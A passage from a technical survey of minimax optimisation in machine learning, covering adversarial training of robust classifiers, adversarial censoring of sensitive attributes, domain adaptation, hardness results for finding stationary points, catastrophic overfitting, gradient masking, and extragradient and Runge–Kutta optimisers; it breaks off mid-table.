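Circling and stalling both depend on an inner player that moves gradually from its last position, as discriminators and censoring adversaries do because they keep their parameters between steps. *Convergences for Minimax Optimization Problems over Infinite-Dimensional Spaces* (Furuya, Okuda and colleagues, 2023) covers domain adaptation and generative adversarial networks with one formula, and Furuya and colleagues expect both to have the same instability. If the outer player could choose the distribution of the features directly, the problem could be convex for that player and concave for the discriminator. But an encoder controls the distribution only through its network parameters, which generally destroys the convexity. Even with convexity, training can circle, as in the uv example. Furuya and colleagues prove convergence under stronger conditions,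 which are similar to the common practice of limiting how steep the discriminator can be.

Robust training largely avoids the lag because PGD starts each search afresh and can find a different attack if the best response has jumped. The search may still find a poor attack, or only one of several that matter.

Discarding old attacks helps only if the outer player also moves in small steps. Suppose u and v in the game uv must lie between −1 and 1, and each player in turn makes its best reply to the other's last choice. If v is 1, the outer player picks −1, the inner player answers with −1, the outer player switches to 1, and the inner player returns to 1, so the cycle repeats forever. The same can happen when a designer trains a classifier to completion on a fixed set of attacked images, computes new attacks and starts again. If the outer player instead takes small steps and the inner player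 replies fully to each one, u stays within one step of 0.

Hamm's minimax filter applies the same remedy to censoring. This is practical because its adversary is only a logistic regression. A deep adversary would need a full training run at every encoder step.

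## Whether solutions exist and how hard they are to find

In robust learning, the classifier and the attacker may have no equilibrium if each must commit to a single choice. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, give an example in which each input is one number. Half of the data have label −1 and lie at 0. The other half have label +1 and are split evenly between −1 and 1. The attacker may move each input by at most 1, and the designer has two classifiers:

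- A predicts +1 below −1/2 and −1 elsewhere;
- B predicts +1 above 1/2 and −1 elsewhere.

Each classifier misclassifies 25 per cent of the unaltered data and all of the data when attacked. The attacker moves every positive input to 0, where both classifiers predict −1, and moves the inputs at 0 to −1 against A or to 1 against B. If the attacker prepares for A, the designer can cut the error to 50 per cent by switching to B. The attacker then prepares for B, which makes A the better choice again, as in matching pennies.

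Random choices restore the equilibrium. If the designer picks A or B by a coin toss, an attack on an input at 0 works half the time, and the total error is 75 per cent. If the attacker also tosses a coin between −1 and 1, neither player can gain by changing strategy. Meunier and colleagues prove that min-max equals max-min whenever both players may randomise, for any family of classifiers and under mild conditions on the loss. The average loss is linear in the players' probabilities, even if it is a complicated function of a network's parameters. The attacker always has an optimal strategy, but the designer may only have strategies that come arbitrarily close to optimal.

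The example depends on the short list of classifiers. A third classifier that always predicts −1 has an error rate of 50 per cent under every attack, and an attacker who moves all the inputs to 0 causes at least that much error for any classifier. This pair is an equilibrium without coin tosses. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, prove a general version for two classes. If the designer may assign any region of the input space to each class, and the attacker chooses how to redistribute each class within the budget, an equilibrium exists in which the classifier needs no randomness. When the classes are equally common, the error rate at this equilibrium is

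½ (1 − D)

where D is the smallest total variation distance to which the attacker can bring the two classes. In the example D is 0, because the attacker can put both classes at the same point. Pydi and Jog leave open whether the result extends to more classes or other losses.

A real network cannot represent every region, so randomness might still help it. Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of up to four networks on CIFAR-10 and improved robust accuracy by just over 1 percentage point compared with a single network. A mixture of two took about four times as long to train as one network, and a mixture of four took twelve times as long. They kept the better of two runs for each setting, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

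### Approximate stationary points

For games over network parameters, even finding out whether a saddle point exists can be infeasible. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, prove that this is NP-hard in general, and that allowing a fixed amount of error does not help. Theorists therefore study a weaker goal. A pair (u, v) is an approximate stationary point if, for all allowed u′ and v′,

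−∇ᵤf(u, v) · (u′ − u) ≤ τ

∇ᵥf(u, v) · (v′ − v) ≤ τ

Here τ is the tolerance, which most papers write as ε. Based on the gradients at the current point, neither player can expect to gain more than τ by moving alone to any allowed point.

A stationary pair always exists if each player chooses from a box and the gradients are continuous. One step of gradient descent-ascent, followed by a move to the nearest point in the box, maps the box continuously into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this map leaves some point unchanged, and that point is stationary. For example, (u − v)² has no saddle point when u and v lie between 0 and 1, but every pair with u = v is stationary.

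Stationarity is a weak requirement, so a stationary point may be a bad solution. In the game v² − u² + 2uv from the previous section, training stalled at a corner that is stationary but is the outer player's worst choice. Better solutions, such as local saddle points and local minimax points, must also be stationary, so a proof that stationary points are hard to find applies to them too.

### The ladder of difficulty

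*Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the difficulty depends on the shape of f. In the table, d is the number of variables each player controls, and neither player's choices restrict the other's.

| f in u | f in v | Goal | Gradient computations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | Concave | A solution close to the global optimum | Polynomial in d and log(1/τ) |
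| Not convex | Concave | A local solution | Polynomial in d and 1/τ |
| Not convex | Not concave | An approximate stationary point | Exponential in d or 1/τ, in the worst case |

Tightening τ from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles log(1/τ) but multiplies 1/τ by 100. The middle row includes ordinary minimisation, since f need not depend on v. In that case, gradient descent finds a stationary point in about 1/τ² steps, but no efficient method can find the global minimum of every such function.

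### What PPAD-hard means

Most results for the bottom row concern PPAD, a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. In the standard example, End-of-the-Line, a short program gives each of 2ᴺ nodes at most one predecessor and one successor, so the nodes form separate lines and loops. Given a node that starts a line, the task is to find another end of a line. One must exist, because the line cannot go on forever or loop back on itself. With N = 100 there are about 10³⁰ nodes, and nobody knows a method that always avoids walking through roughly that many.

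A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for it would also solve End-of-the-Line fast. One example is finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game that is not zero-sum. These hardness results assume that PPAD has problems no fast method can solve, which nobody has proved.

### Hardness results from 2020 to 2026

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding approximate stationary points is PPAD-hard, but only when the players' constraints are coupled, so that the outer player's choice limits what the inner player may do. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) gave a simpler proof and showed that coupling can make even a bilinear f hard, although bilinear games are among the easiest when the constraints are independent. None of the three tasks has coupled constraints, because a classifier does not change the attacker's budget and an encoder does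 not limit which parameters a discriminator may use.

Bernasconi and Castiglioni closed this gap in February 2026 with *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, which proves that finding approximate stationary points is PPAD-hard when each variable can take any value between 0 and 1 regardless of the others. Unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time, no method can find these points for every smooth f in time polynomial in d and 1/τ.

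That did not rule out a method that needs few gradients but computes for a very long time between them. In May, Bernasconi and colleagues ruled this out too. They proved that any method that uses only the values and gradients of f at chosen points needs exponentially many of them in the worst case, however much computing power it has. The proof does not depend on any unproved assumption about PPAD.

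The functions in these proofs were complicated, so problems with simpler functions might still have been easy to solve. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, June 2026) extended PPAD-hardness to quadratic functions, even when f has no squared terms and each variable appears in at most three terms. A different group obtained similar results at about the same time. The small quadratic examples in earlier sections are easy to solve by hand, but quadratics with many variables, each confined to an interval, can be as hard as any problem in PPAD.

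In *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026) instead reduced the number of variables to one per player. Their October result is weaker because it shows hardness for CLS, a class inside PPAD that captures the search for stationary points in ordinary minimisation. Unless CLS is easy, no method runs in time polynomial in log(1/τ), so obtaining many digits of accuracy is hard. They also proved that a deterministic method needs at least on the order of 1/√τ requests, so making τ a hundred times smaller multiplies this minimum by ten. Moderate accuracy still takes little computation with two variables, because a program can check a grid of about 1/τ² points.

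### Why imitation fails in a zero-sum game

Many hardness proofs for other games make one player imitate the other. Let F be a function whose fixed points, where F(z) = z, are hard to find. One player chooses u as close as possible to F(v), and the other chooses v as close as possible to u. At an equilibrium, v = u and u = F(v), so anyone who finds an equilibrium has found a fixed point of F.

Giving both players a reason to keep u and v close requires two separate goals, because in a zero-sum game, if one player gains by closing the distance between them, the other gains by widening it. Daskalakis and colleagues avoided this problem by using coupled constraints to hold u and v together.

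Bernasconi and Castiglioni let the players separate and used the distance between them as a signal. They translated End-of-the-Line into two other PPAD-hard problems:

- a circuit of logic gates with loops, in which the task is to find values that are consistent with every gate;
- a box with a force that varies linearly from place to place, in which the task is to find a point where the force vanishes or only presses against the walls.

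Each value in the circuit is represented by a group of variables from both players, and is 1 if the players' variables are far apart and 0 if they are close. When a gate should output 0, the terms that remain in f depend only on the distance, and whichever player gains by closing it does so. When a gate should output 1, another term has to drive the players apart. Brouwer's theorem implies that no term of the kind the proof needs can always do this, because some stationary point with u = v remains. The proof therefore uses a term for which any such point solves the force problem. Every stationary point of the whole game then gives either consistent values for the circuit or a solution to the force problem, and either one solves End-of-the-Line.

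The gates also interfere with one another, because changing a value affects every gate that uses it. The proof makes n copies of each group of variables and gives each copy a different offset. The interference grows only like log n, while the range of the offsets grows like n. With enough copies, some offsets nearly cancel the interference, and those copies work as intended.

The May proof uses the same design but adds a gate that evaluates a hidden function, which a method can learn about only by querying its values.

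### Hidden convexity

Some games that are neither convex nor concave in their parameters are simple in terms of the networks' outputs. Suppose the outer player's output is p = u + u³, the inner player's is q = v + v³, and the objective is

½(p − 1)² + pq − ½q²

This function is convex in p and concave in q, with its only saddle point at p = q = ½. It is neither convex in u nor concave in v, but it has no other stationary point, because the slope of p with respect to u is never zero, and neither is the slope of q with respect to v. If p were u³, its slope would be zero at u = 0, and training could stall at p = q = 0, even though the outer player could still do better by raising p.

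Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis proved in December 2025 that wide networks can avoid such stalls. In their game, each player is a network with one hidden layer. The objective is strongly convex in the outer network's outputs and strongly concave in the inner network's, and the term that couples the outputs is bilinear. With suitable random starting weights, alternating gradient descent-ascent then reaches a saddle point with high probability, in a number of steps that grows only like log(1/τ). Both hidden layers must have a width of at least about

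μ² n³ / d₀

where μ measures how strongly curved the objective is in the outputs, n is the number of training examples and d₀ is the number of input values. The proof shows that networks this wide reach the solution before their weights have moved far enough for the outputs to stop responding to them.

The required width is very large for ordinary datasets. With μ = 1 and constant and logarithmic factors omitted, a network would need about 1.3 million hidden units for 1,000 MNIST digits of 784 pixels each, and about 280 billion for all 60,000 training digits. For ordinary minimisation, the required width grows only in proportion to n. The theorem also assumes that a saddle point exists and that the activation functions are smooth, which excludes rectified linear units.

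A later result does not require the hidden structure but gives a weaker guarantee. *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* (Dong, Yao and Zhang, 2026) adds a penalty to f for the amount the inner player could still gain by a short move, then minimises the sum over both u and v. This finds an approximate stationary point in about 1/τ² gradient computations, apart from logarithmic factors, if f satisfies certain conditions. The main condition holds, for example, if f curves up or down in every direction of v wherever its slope in v is zero. Networks with rectified linear units fail this test because scaling one layer up and the next one down leaves f unchanged.

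The method can find a point where the inner player's response is poor. In a regression example that Dong and colleagues use to illustrate their condition, f is 0 at one stationary point, but its worst-case value for the same u is 12.5.

### What the theorems imply for the three tasks

The hardness theorems rule out a solver that is guaranteed to be fast on every smooth game, so a speed guarantee for a real task has to use some special property of that task. The theorems concern worst-case games constructed for the proofs, and they do not show that training a robust classifier or a domain-invariant encoder is as hard.

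Censoring and domain adaptation have such a property. The inner player minimises a log loss, which is convex in that player's outputs, so the objective is concave in those outputs for any fixed encoder. If the inner player is a logistic regression, as in Hamm's minimax filter, the objective is also concave in its parameters. This puts the game on the middle row of the ladder, where a local solution can be found in polynomially many steps. With a deep discriminator, the objective is still concave in the discriminator's outputs but no longer in its parameters. The theorem of Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis does not cover that case, because the discriminator takes the encoder's output as its input, so the coupling between them is not bilinear.

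In robust learning, the inner player maximises the log loss instead of minimising it. The objective is therefore convex in the classifier's outputs, whereas maximisation is generally easier when the objective is concave. Even for a linear classifier, the objective is convex in the perturbation δ, and the inner problem is easy only because the best response has a formula. The penalised game of Sinha and colleagues is an exception, and belongs in the middle row when its penalty is large enough to make the inner problem strongly concave.

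No theorem places robust training with the usual per-pixel budget in an easier row of the table. The evidence that it works comes from attacking the trained classifier, which can be done whether or not training reached a stationary point.

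## When the inner player is too weak, too strong or has the wrong loss

Training lowers f(u, v), the value that the current inner player has reached, which may be well below the worst case φ(u):

f(u, v) = φ(u) − inner maximisation error

An inner player that falls short of the maximum always makes the outer player look better than it is. The outer player can therefore lower f either by lowering the worst case or by increasing the inner player's error, and the training loss alone does not show which has happened.

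### Catastrophic overfitting

Training with a one-step attack takes only twice as much computation as ordinary training, so it would be a faster replacement for PGD training if it worked. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way had 0% accuracy under PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed in *Fast is better than free* that one-step training often works at first and then suddenly fails, which they called catastrophic overfitting. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, in per cent. The test attack was PGD with 50 steps and 10 random starts.

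| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the clean image | 85.2 | 0.0 | 12 |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.1 | 38.9 | 8 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.8 | 46.1 | 12 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.1 | 0.0 | 12 |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.5 | 50.7 | 69 |

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracks the collapse during training. Until about the 23rd pass through the data, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5 per cent above the loss under the one-step attack, so the one-step inner player was nearly as strong as PGD. Then, within a single pass, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1 per cent to zero, while accuracy under the one-step attack rose from 43.5 to 86.7 per cent.

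A one-step attack is exact only if the gradient stays the same throughout the budget, as it does for a linear classifier. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how much the gradient varies using the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. The cosine dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse, so the two gradients had become nearly perpendicular.

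The one-step attack can fail when the loss is curved. Suppose the attack can change a single pixel by any δ between −1 and 1, and the loss is 1 + sin(1.5πδ). At δ = 0 the loss is 1 and the slope is positive, so the one-step attack moves to δ = 1, where the loss is 0. The attacked image is easier to classify than the clean one. The worst change is δ = 1/3, with a loss of 2, and PGD with steps of 0.1 gets above 1.95. If training uses only δ = 1, the outer player can lower its training loss by curving the loss in this way, because training never measures the loss at δ = 1/3.

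Wong and colleagues thought that a random start helps by exposing the network to more varied attacks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by restricting PGD to perturbations that change every pixel by exactly ε. A network trained on these less varied attacks was as robust as one trained with unrestricted PGD, at 50.6 per cent against 50.5. Andriushchenko and Flammarion concluded that a random start helps mainly because it makes the average perturbation smaller, and a straight-line approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. Training with a one-step attack of 7/255 and no randomness gave 45.4 per cent robust accuracy, about the same as the 45.6 per cent with a random start. The random start worked only up to a budget of 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero.

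The paper's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of 1 minus the cosine to the training loss. It prevented the collapse even at 32/255, but it made one-step training about three times slower, losing much of the time saved by taking only one step.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined why training does not recover from this failure. Pan saved a network's weights every 100 batches. Over one interval, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44 to 11 per cent, while clean accuracy rose from 73 to 80 per cent. Pan then measured the training loss along a straight line from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The loss changed by at most 7.5 per cent, although about three quarters of the robustness disappeared. Because the loss is nearly flat in that direction, its gradient hardly pushes the weights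 back towards the robust average.

Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD drops on held-out images. This prevented every collapse and reached 50.5 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The reset works only if the average stays robust for long enough. With plain one-step training the average eventually loses its robustness too, so Pan also had to add penalties that keep a network's outputs similar on clean and attacked images.

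*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes the network as overfitting to the weak attack, and the same collapse occurs with a different one-step attack. The name "catastrophic overfitting" can mislead, because the network has not memorised its training images. Preventing the collapse does not prevent robust overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that networks trained with GradAlign never collapsed in up to 200 passes but still lost a little robustness when training went on too long.

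### Gradient masking

A network masks its gradients if damaging changes to the input exist within the budget but following the gradient does not find them. Catastrophic overfitting causes this by accident. After the collapse in Pan's experiment, the network had a robust accuracy of 86 per cent under a three-step attack, but ten steps of PGD broke it, so testing with only the weaker attack would have missed the failure.

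Very confident predictions can have the same effect. At a margin of m, the slope of the logistic loss is about exp(−m). PGD uses only the sign of each slope, so a small slope does not matter until the computer rounds it to zero. At a margin of 200, the slope is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, so PGD does not move. A designer could produce such margins without changing any predictions by multiplying a network's final scores by a large constant.

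Many published defences have relied on gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one major conference and found that seven relied on it. Some used steps that have no useful gradient, such as rounding. Others added randomness, or passed the input through so many stages that the gradient vanished or exploded. The paper also presented attacks that get round each kind of masking. For example, an attacker can replace a step that has no gradient with a smooth approximation, or average the gradient over many random draws.

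One warning sign of gradient masking is that a network resists attackers who can compute its gradients but fails against those who cannot (*Defense Through Diverse Directions*, 2020). Knowing the gradients should never make an attack weaker. Researchers often check for five such signs, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that a defence can pass all five checks and still depend on masking.

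*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that AutoAttack's developers re-tested more than 50 defences and found lower robust accuracy than published in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. It also cites 2025 work showing that TRADES can mask gradients under some settings of batch size, learning rate and β.

### Censoring adversaries that miss what remains

The same error in censoring is a privacy leak that is not visible in the training log. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, measured this leak on Twitter messages. In one dataset, each message was labelled as African-American or Standard American English, as a proxy for the writer's race. The task was to predict whether the message had contained a positive or a negative emoji, or whether it mentioned another user. A second dataset had labels for the writer's sex and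 whether they were under 35. All the labels were evenly split, so guessing gave 50 per cent accuracy.

Elazar and Goldberg trained a recurrent network as the encoder, with a small adversary behind a gradient reversal layer. They then froze the encoder and trained a fresh attacker with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same messages. For emoji and race, the fresh attacker reached 56.0 per cent accuracy, although the adversary's 49.0 per cent had looked like perfect censoring. With 10,000 test messages, the standard error is about half a point, so chance does not explain the gap. The attacker reached 59.7 per cent on messages that the encoder had never seen.

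| Task | Hidden attribute | Attack accuracy, no censoring | Attack accuracy, censored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention | Sex | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

The adversary and the attacker could compute the same functions, so the adversary was not too small. The likely cause is that the adversary lagged behind an encoder that changed at every step, while the attacker had a fixed target. Elazar and Goldberg also ruled out that the encoder had removed race from its training messages but failed to generalise. New attackers did no worse on held-out parts of the training set, where they reached between 58.1 and 64.3 per cent across the four cases.

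Strengthening the adversary helped only a little. For emoji and race, larger adversaries did not help. Training five adversaries at once, each initialized differently, reduced the leak to 54.8 per cent, but with ten the encoder could not learn the task. Raising the adversary's weight to 5 also left task accuracy at 50 per cent. No setting completely removed the leak for any attribute.

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, found similar leaks in photographs, reviews and medical records, and then built a stronger attack. Their attacker has some inputs with known sensitive labels and can run the encoder on them. The attacker

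1. trains an ordinary, uncensored network to predict s from these inputs;
2. trains a small network to turn each censored representation z into the features that the uncensored network computes for the same input;
3. trains a classifier to predict s from the converted features.

| Task | Hidden attribute | Guessing | No censoring | Censored | Censored, after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
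| Sex, from a face | Race | 42.5 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 59.4 |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Type of scene | 1.4 | 31.0 | 12.6 | 19.7 |
| Score of a review | Author | 15.9 | 33.1 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
| Risk of death, from medical records | Age group | 16.0 | 32.5 | 32.0 | 32.6 |

The conversion in step 2 takes only z as input, so it cannot add information about s. The representation therefore already contained whatever the second attack recovered and the first attack missed. On face and review data, giving the adversary more weight in training even made the attribute easier to recover afterwards.

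The same problem appeared in later work on medical text. In *Adversarial Learning of Privacy-Preserving Text Representations for De-Identification of Medical Records*, Friedrich, Köhn and colleagues (2019) wanted hospitals to share representations of patient notes without revealing names, places or dates. They trained an adversary to detect whether two encoded sentences were the same or differed in one such detail. At first, they trained all the networks together with gradient reversal. When they then froze the encoder and trained the adversary for another 20 passes through the data, its accuracy rose above 80 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

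### Testing a frozen model with new opponents

These results lead to the same test for a robust classifier and a censored representation. The tester should

1. freeze the outer player;
2. train or run new opponents against it until they stop improving, on data not used in training;
3. include opponents that are stronger than the one in training and different in kind;
4. report the result of the most successful one.

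For a robust classifier, a stronger opponent is an attack with more steps and starting points, and a different kind of opponent is an attack that uses no gradients. For a censored representation, the stronger or different opponents are larger networks, other types of classifier and conversions like Song and Shmatikov's. In domain adaptation, a newly trained discriminator can check how well the features match, but a small set of labelled target examples is a better test because the aim is accuracy on the target domain.

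A failed attack proves little about whether a network is robust. For very small networks, formal verification can compute the exact robust accuracy. Wong and colleagues did this for an MNIST network with a budget of 0.1. The network classified 97.5 per cent of digits correctly under PGD, but only 96.8 per cent under every allowed change. Verification was too slow for the same kind of network at a budget of 0.3.

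A test of a censored representation also covers only the attributes the tester thinks of. Song and Shmatikov trained classifiers to recognise sex from faces of a single race, then applied them to faces of four races. An attacker could recover race from the features with about 61 per cent accuracy, almost as well as when the training data included all four. No adversary could have censored race during that training, because every example had the same race label.

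### A discriminator that is too good

More training for the inner player does not always help, because a discriminator can become so accurate that the encoder stops learning. Let t be the discriminator's score for an input, and let D = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) be its probability that the input is from the source domain. For a target input, the discriminator's loss is −log(1 − D). The encoder tries to raise this, so it minimises log(1 − D), whose slope is

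d/dt log(1 − D) = −D

If the discriminator correctly identifies a target input with near certainty, D and the slope are both close to zero. The encoder therefore gets almost no gradient from the inputs that most need to change.

The encoder's gradient also depends on how steeply t changes with the features z, but a steeper t does not make up for the small D. Suppose source features lie at z = 1 and target features at z = −1, and the discriminator's score is t = kz. Increasing k always lowers the discriminator's loss. The table shows the size of the gradient with respect to z for a target input as k grows.

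| k | D for a target input | Gradient with reversal | Gradient with inverted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 1.76 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.033 | 4.97 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.00045 | 10.0 |

This is the same problem as the flat Jensen–Shannon divergence between domains that do not overlap.

The last column shows the remedy that Goodfellow and colleagues used for their generator in 2014. Instead of maximising the discriminator's loss on the true labels, the encoder minimises its loss on inverted ones. For a target input, it minimises −log D, as if the correct answer were "source". The slope is then

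d/dt (−log D) = −(1 − D)

Both slopes are negative, so both versions push t up, towards "source". But with inverted labels, the push is strongest when the discriminator is confidently right, and the encoder's loss cannot fall below zero.

With inverted labels, the encoder and the discriminator no longer optimise the same function with opposite signs, so the theory of minimax points doesn't strictly apply. The gradient also grows with k, so a very steep discriminator can now make the encoder's updates too large. Limiting the steepness, as a Wasserstein critic does, keeps the gradient from becoming too small or too large.

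Saturation need not occur if the features of the two groups overlap, because then even a perfect discriminator often outputs probabilities well away from 0 and 1. Alsulaimawi and Liu's encoder adds random noise to its features, which may be why their results kept improving as the number of adversary steps per encoder step increased to ten.

### Cross-entropy and classification error

In robust learning, the attacker usually maximises the log loss, also called cross-entropy, but what matters to the user is whether the prediction is wrong. The two can disagree when there are more than two labels. Suppose the first label is correct and two attacks lead to these probabilities:

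| Attack | Probabilities | Log loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.92 | Correct |
| B | 0.45, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.80 | Wrong |

An attacker who maximises the log loss can choose a perturbation that leaves the prediction correct and overlook one that makes it wrong. With ten labels, a prediction can be either correct or wrong at any log loss between 0.69 and 2.30.

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey et al., 2023) argues that the log loss suits the outer player but not the inner one. The log loss, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the classification error, which counts 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. The outer player can therefore keep the error small by making the log loss small, but the inner player can raise the log loss without causing an error.

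They therefore gave the two players different objectives. Let Mⱼ be the score of a wrong label j minus the score of the correct label, so that the prediction is wrong when some Mⱼ is positive. As *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out the method, the inner player

1. picks a random starting change for each wrong label j;
2. takes gradient steps that raise Mⱼ, projecting each change back into the budget;
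3. keeps the change with the largest Mⱼ.

The outer player then lowers the log loss at that change. In the example, the best Mⱼ is negative for A and positive for B, so the inner player would choose B.

Robey and colleagues reported that this attack matched the strongest existing ones and sometimes beat them. Training with it gave about the same robustness as ordinary adversarial training, but without robust overfitting. The wrong loss therefore seems to have reduced peak robustness only a little. The correction also takes a lot of computation, because it needs a separate search for every wrong label, or 9 searches per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet.

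### Adversaries that are confidently wrong

In censoring, the adversary's loss is suitable, but the encoder's objective can be poor. Suppose an encoder makes its adversary predict, with 99 per cent confidence, "woman" for every man and "man" for every woman. The adversary's loss is 4.6, far above the 0.69 it would get by guessing, so the encoder appears to have done extremely well even though anyone can recover everybody's sex by reversing the adversary's answers.

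Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, proposed training the encoder to make the adversary uncertain instead. The adversary still minimises its log loss, but the encoder and task head minimise

T − λ × (average entropy of the adversary's predictions)

The entropy is highest when the adversary gives every value of s the same probability. In the example it is only 0.06, compared with a maximum of 0.69, so the encoder gains nothing by making the adversary confidently wrong. The encoder's update also does not use the true value of s, so the encoder can learn from examples without sensitive labels, although the adversary still needs some labelled examples.

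A perfect adversary's average loss and average entropy both equal H(s|z), so maximum-entropy training has the same solution as the usual game. The two behave differently only when the adversary is imperfect.

A small example shows why the entropy objective can make training more stable. Suppose the input carries no information about a yes-or-no attribute, and the adversary's score is t = ev, where e is the encoder's only parameter and v is the adversary's. Near t = 0, the adversary's loss is about 0.69 + t²/8, and its entropy is about 0.69 − t²/8. In the usual game, the encoder is trained to increase t² and the adversary to reduce it. With the entropy objective, both are trained to reduce it. In Roy and Boddeti's simulation of a similar model, training circled the solution in the usual game and converged to it with the entropy objective.

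They compared the two objectives on real data by freezing each encoder and attacking it. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Data | Task and hidden attribute | Task, usual game | Task, maximum entropy | Attack, usual game | Attack, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit records | Credit rating; sex | 74.4 | 86.3 | 80.2 | 72.7 |
| Adult census records | Income; sex | 84.4 | 84.6 | 67.7 | 65.5 |
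| Yale B face photographs | Identity; direction of light | 89 | 89 | 57 | 40 |

The improvement is clearest on the photographs, though 40 per cent is still twice the rate expected from guessing among five directions. The photograph figures for the usual game come from an earlier study, which may have used different attackers. About two thirds of the people in the Adult data are men, so always answering "man" would do as well as either attack in the table. The German dataset has only 1,000 records.

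A maximum-entropy loss does not penalize sensitive information that the adversary doesn't use. If the adversary uses only the first number in z, an encoder can maximize the entropy of the adversary's predictions by moving the sensitive information to the second. A newly trained attacker is still needed to check whether z reveals that information.

Friedrich and colleagues dealt with confidently wrong adversaries in a different way, by setting a target for the adversary's loss. After gradient reversal had failed, they trained the encoder to minimise

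T + λ |A − 0.69|

where 0.69 is the loss of a random guess between two answers. A confidently wrong adversary now counts against the encoder as much as an accurate one. The target is not safe by itself, because an adversary that is right three times out of four but always 92 per cent confident also has a loss of 0.69.

Friedrich and colleagues also changed the schedule, freezing the encoder and training the adversary for a full pass through the data before each pass that updated the encoder. In this version, they required the representation to stay the same when they replaced a name or other private detail with any of its nearest neighbours. An adversary that trained for another 50 passes on the frozen encoder did no better than chance with up to 500 neighbours, but broke the encoding every time with 1,000. Because they changed the loss and the schedule together, their results do not show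 which made the difference.

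## Better algorithms for the same game

For f(u, v) = uv, plain gradient steps spiral away from the solution because each player responds to the other's current position and not to its next one. The extragradient method, which Galina Korpelevich published in 1976, corrects this with a trial step:

ũ = u − ηv

ṽ = v + ηu

The players then go back to (u, v) and take the real step with the gradients from the trial point:

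u′ = u − ηṽ = (1 − η²)u − ηv

v′ = v + ηũ = (1 − η²)v + ηu

Squaring the last two lines and adding them cancels the cross terms:

u′² + v′² = (1 − η² + η⁴)(u² + v²)

The factor is below 1 for any η between 0 and 1. From (1, 0) with η = 0.1, the trial point is (1, 0.1) and the real step leads to (0.99, 0.1), which is slightly closer to the solution. After 100 steps the distance is about 0.61 times its starting value, whereas with plain steps it would be 1.64 times.

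Each extragradient step needs two gradient computations. Optimistic steps need only one, because they estimate the next gradient from the last two. If the gradient has just changed by some amount, they assume that it will change by the same amount again:

u′ = u − 2ηv + ηv₋

v′ = v + 2ηu − ηu₋

Here u₋ and v₋ are the values one step earlier. With η = 0.1 and a plain first step, 100 optimistic steps also bring the distance to 0.61 of its starting value, with half the computation. But they converge only when η is below about 0.58, while extragradient steps converge up to 1. Constantinos Daskalakis and others used optimistic steps to train generative adversarial networks in 2017.

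Neither method helps when the best response jumps. In the game v² − u² + 2uv, extragradient started from (0, 0.5) still ends up at the corner where plain training stalled.

### Runge–Kutta optimisers

Acuna and colleagues approached circling differently. Near a suitable equilibrium, infinitely small steps converge, so they looked for finite steps that follow the same path more closely. Runge–Kutta methods, which engineers use to solve differential equations, do this. Let w stand for the parameters of all the players and G(w) for the list of each player's gradient of its own cost. The second-order method, RK2, averages the gradients at the current point and a trial point:

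w̃ = w − ηG(w)

w′ = w − (η/2)(G(w) + G(w̃))

The extragradient step would use G(w̃) alone. The table compares the methods on two of the earlier games. The third column gives each method's distance from the solution of uv after 100 steps of size 0.1, divided by its starting distance. The last column gives the largest step size at which each method converges on 0.5u² + 10uv − 0.5v².

| Method | Gradients per step | Distance on uv | Largest step |
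|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps | 1 | 1.64 | 0.020 |
| Optimistic steps | 1 | 0.61 | 0.060 |
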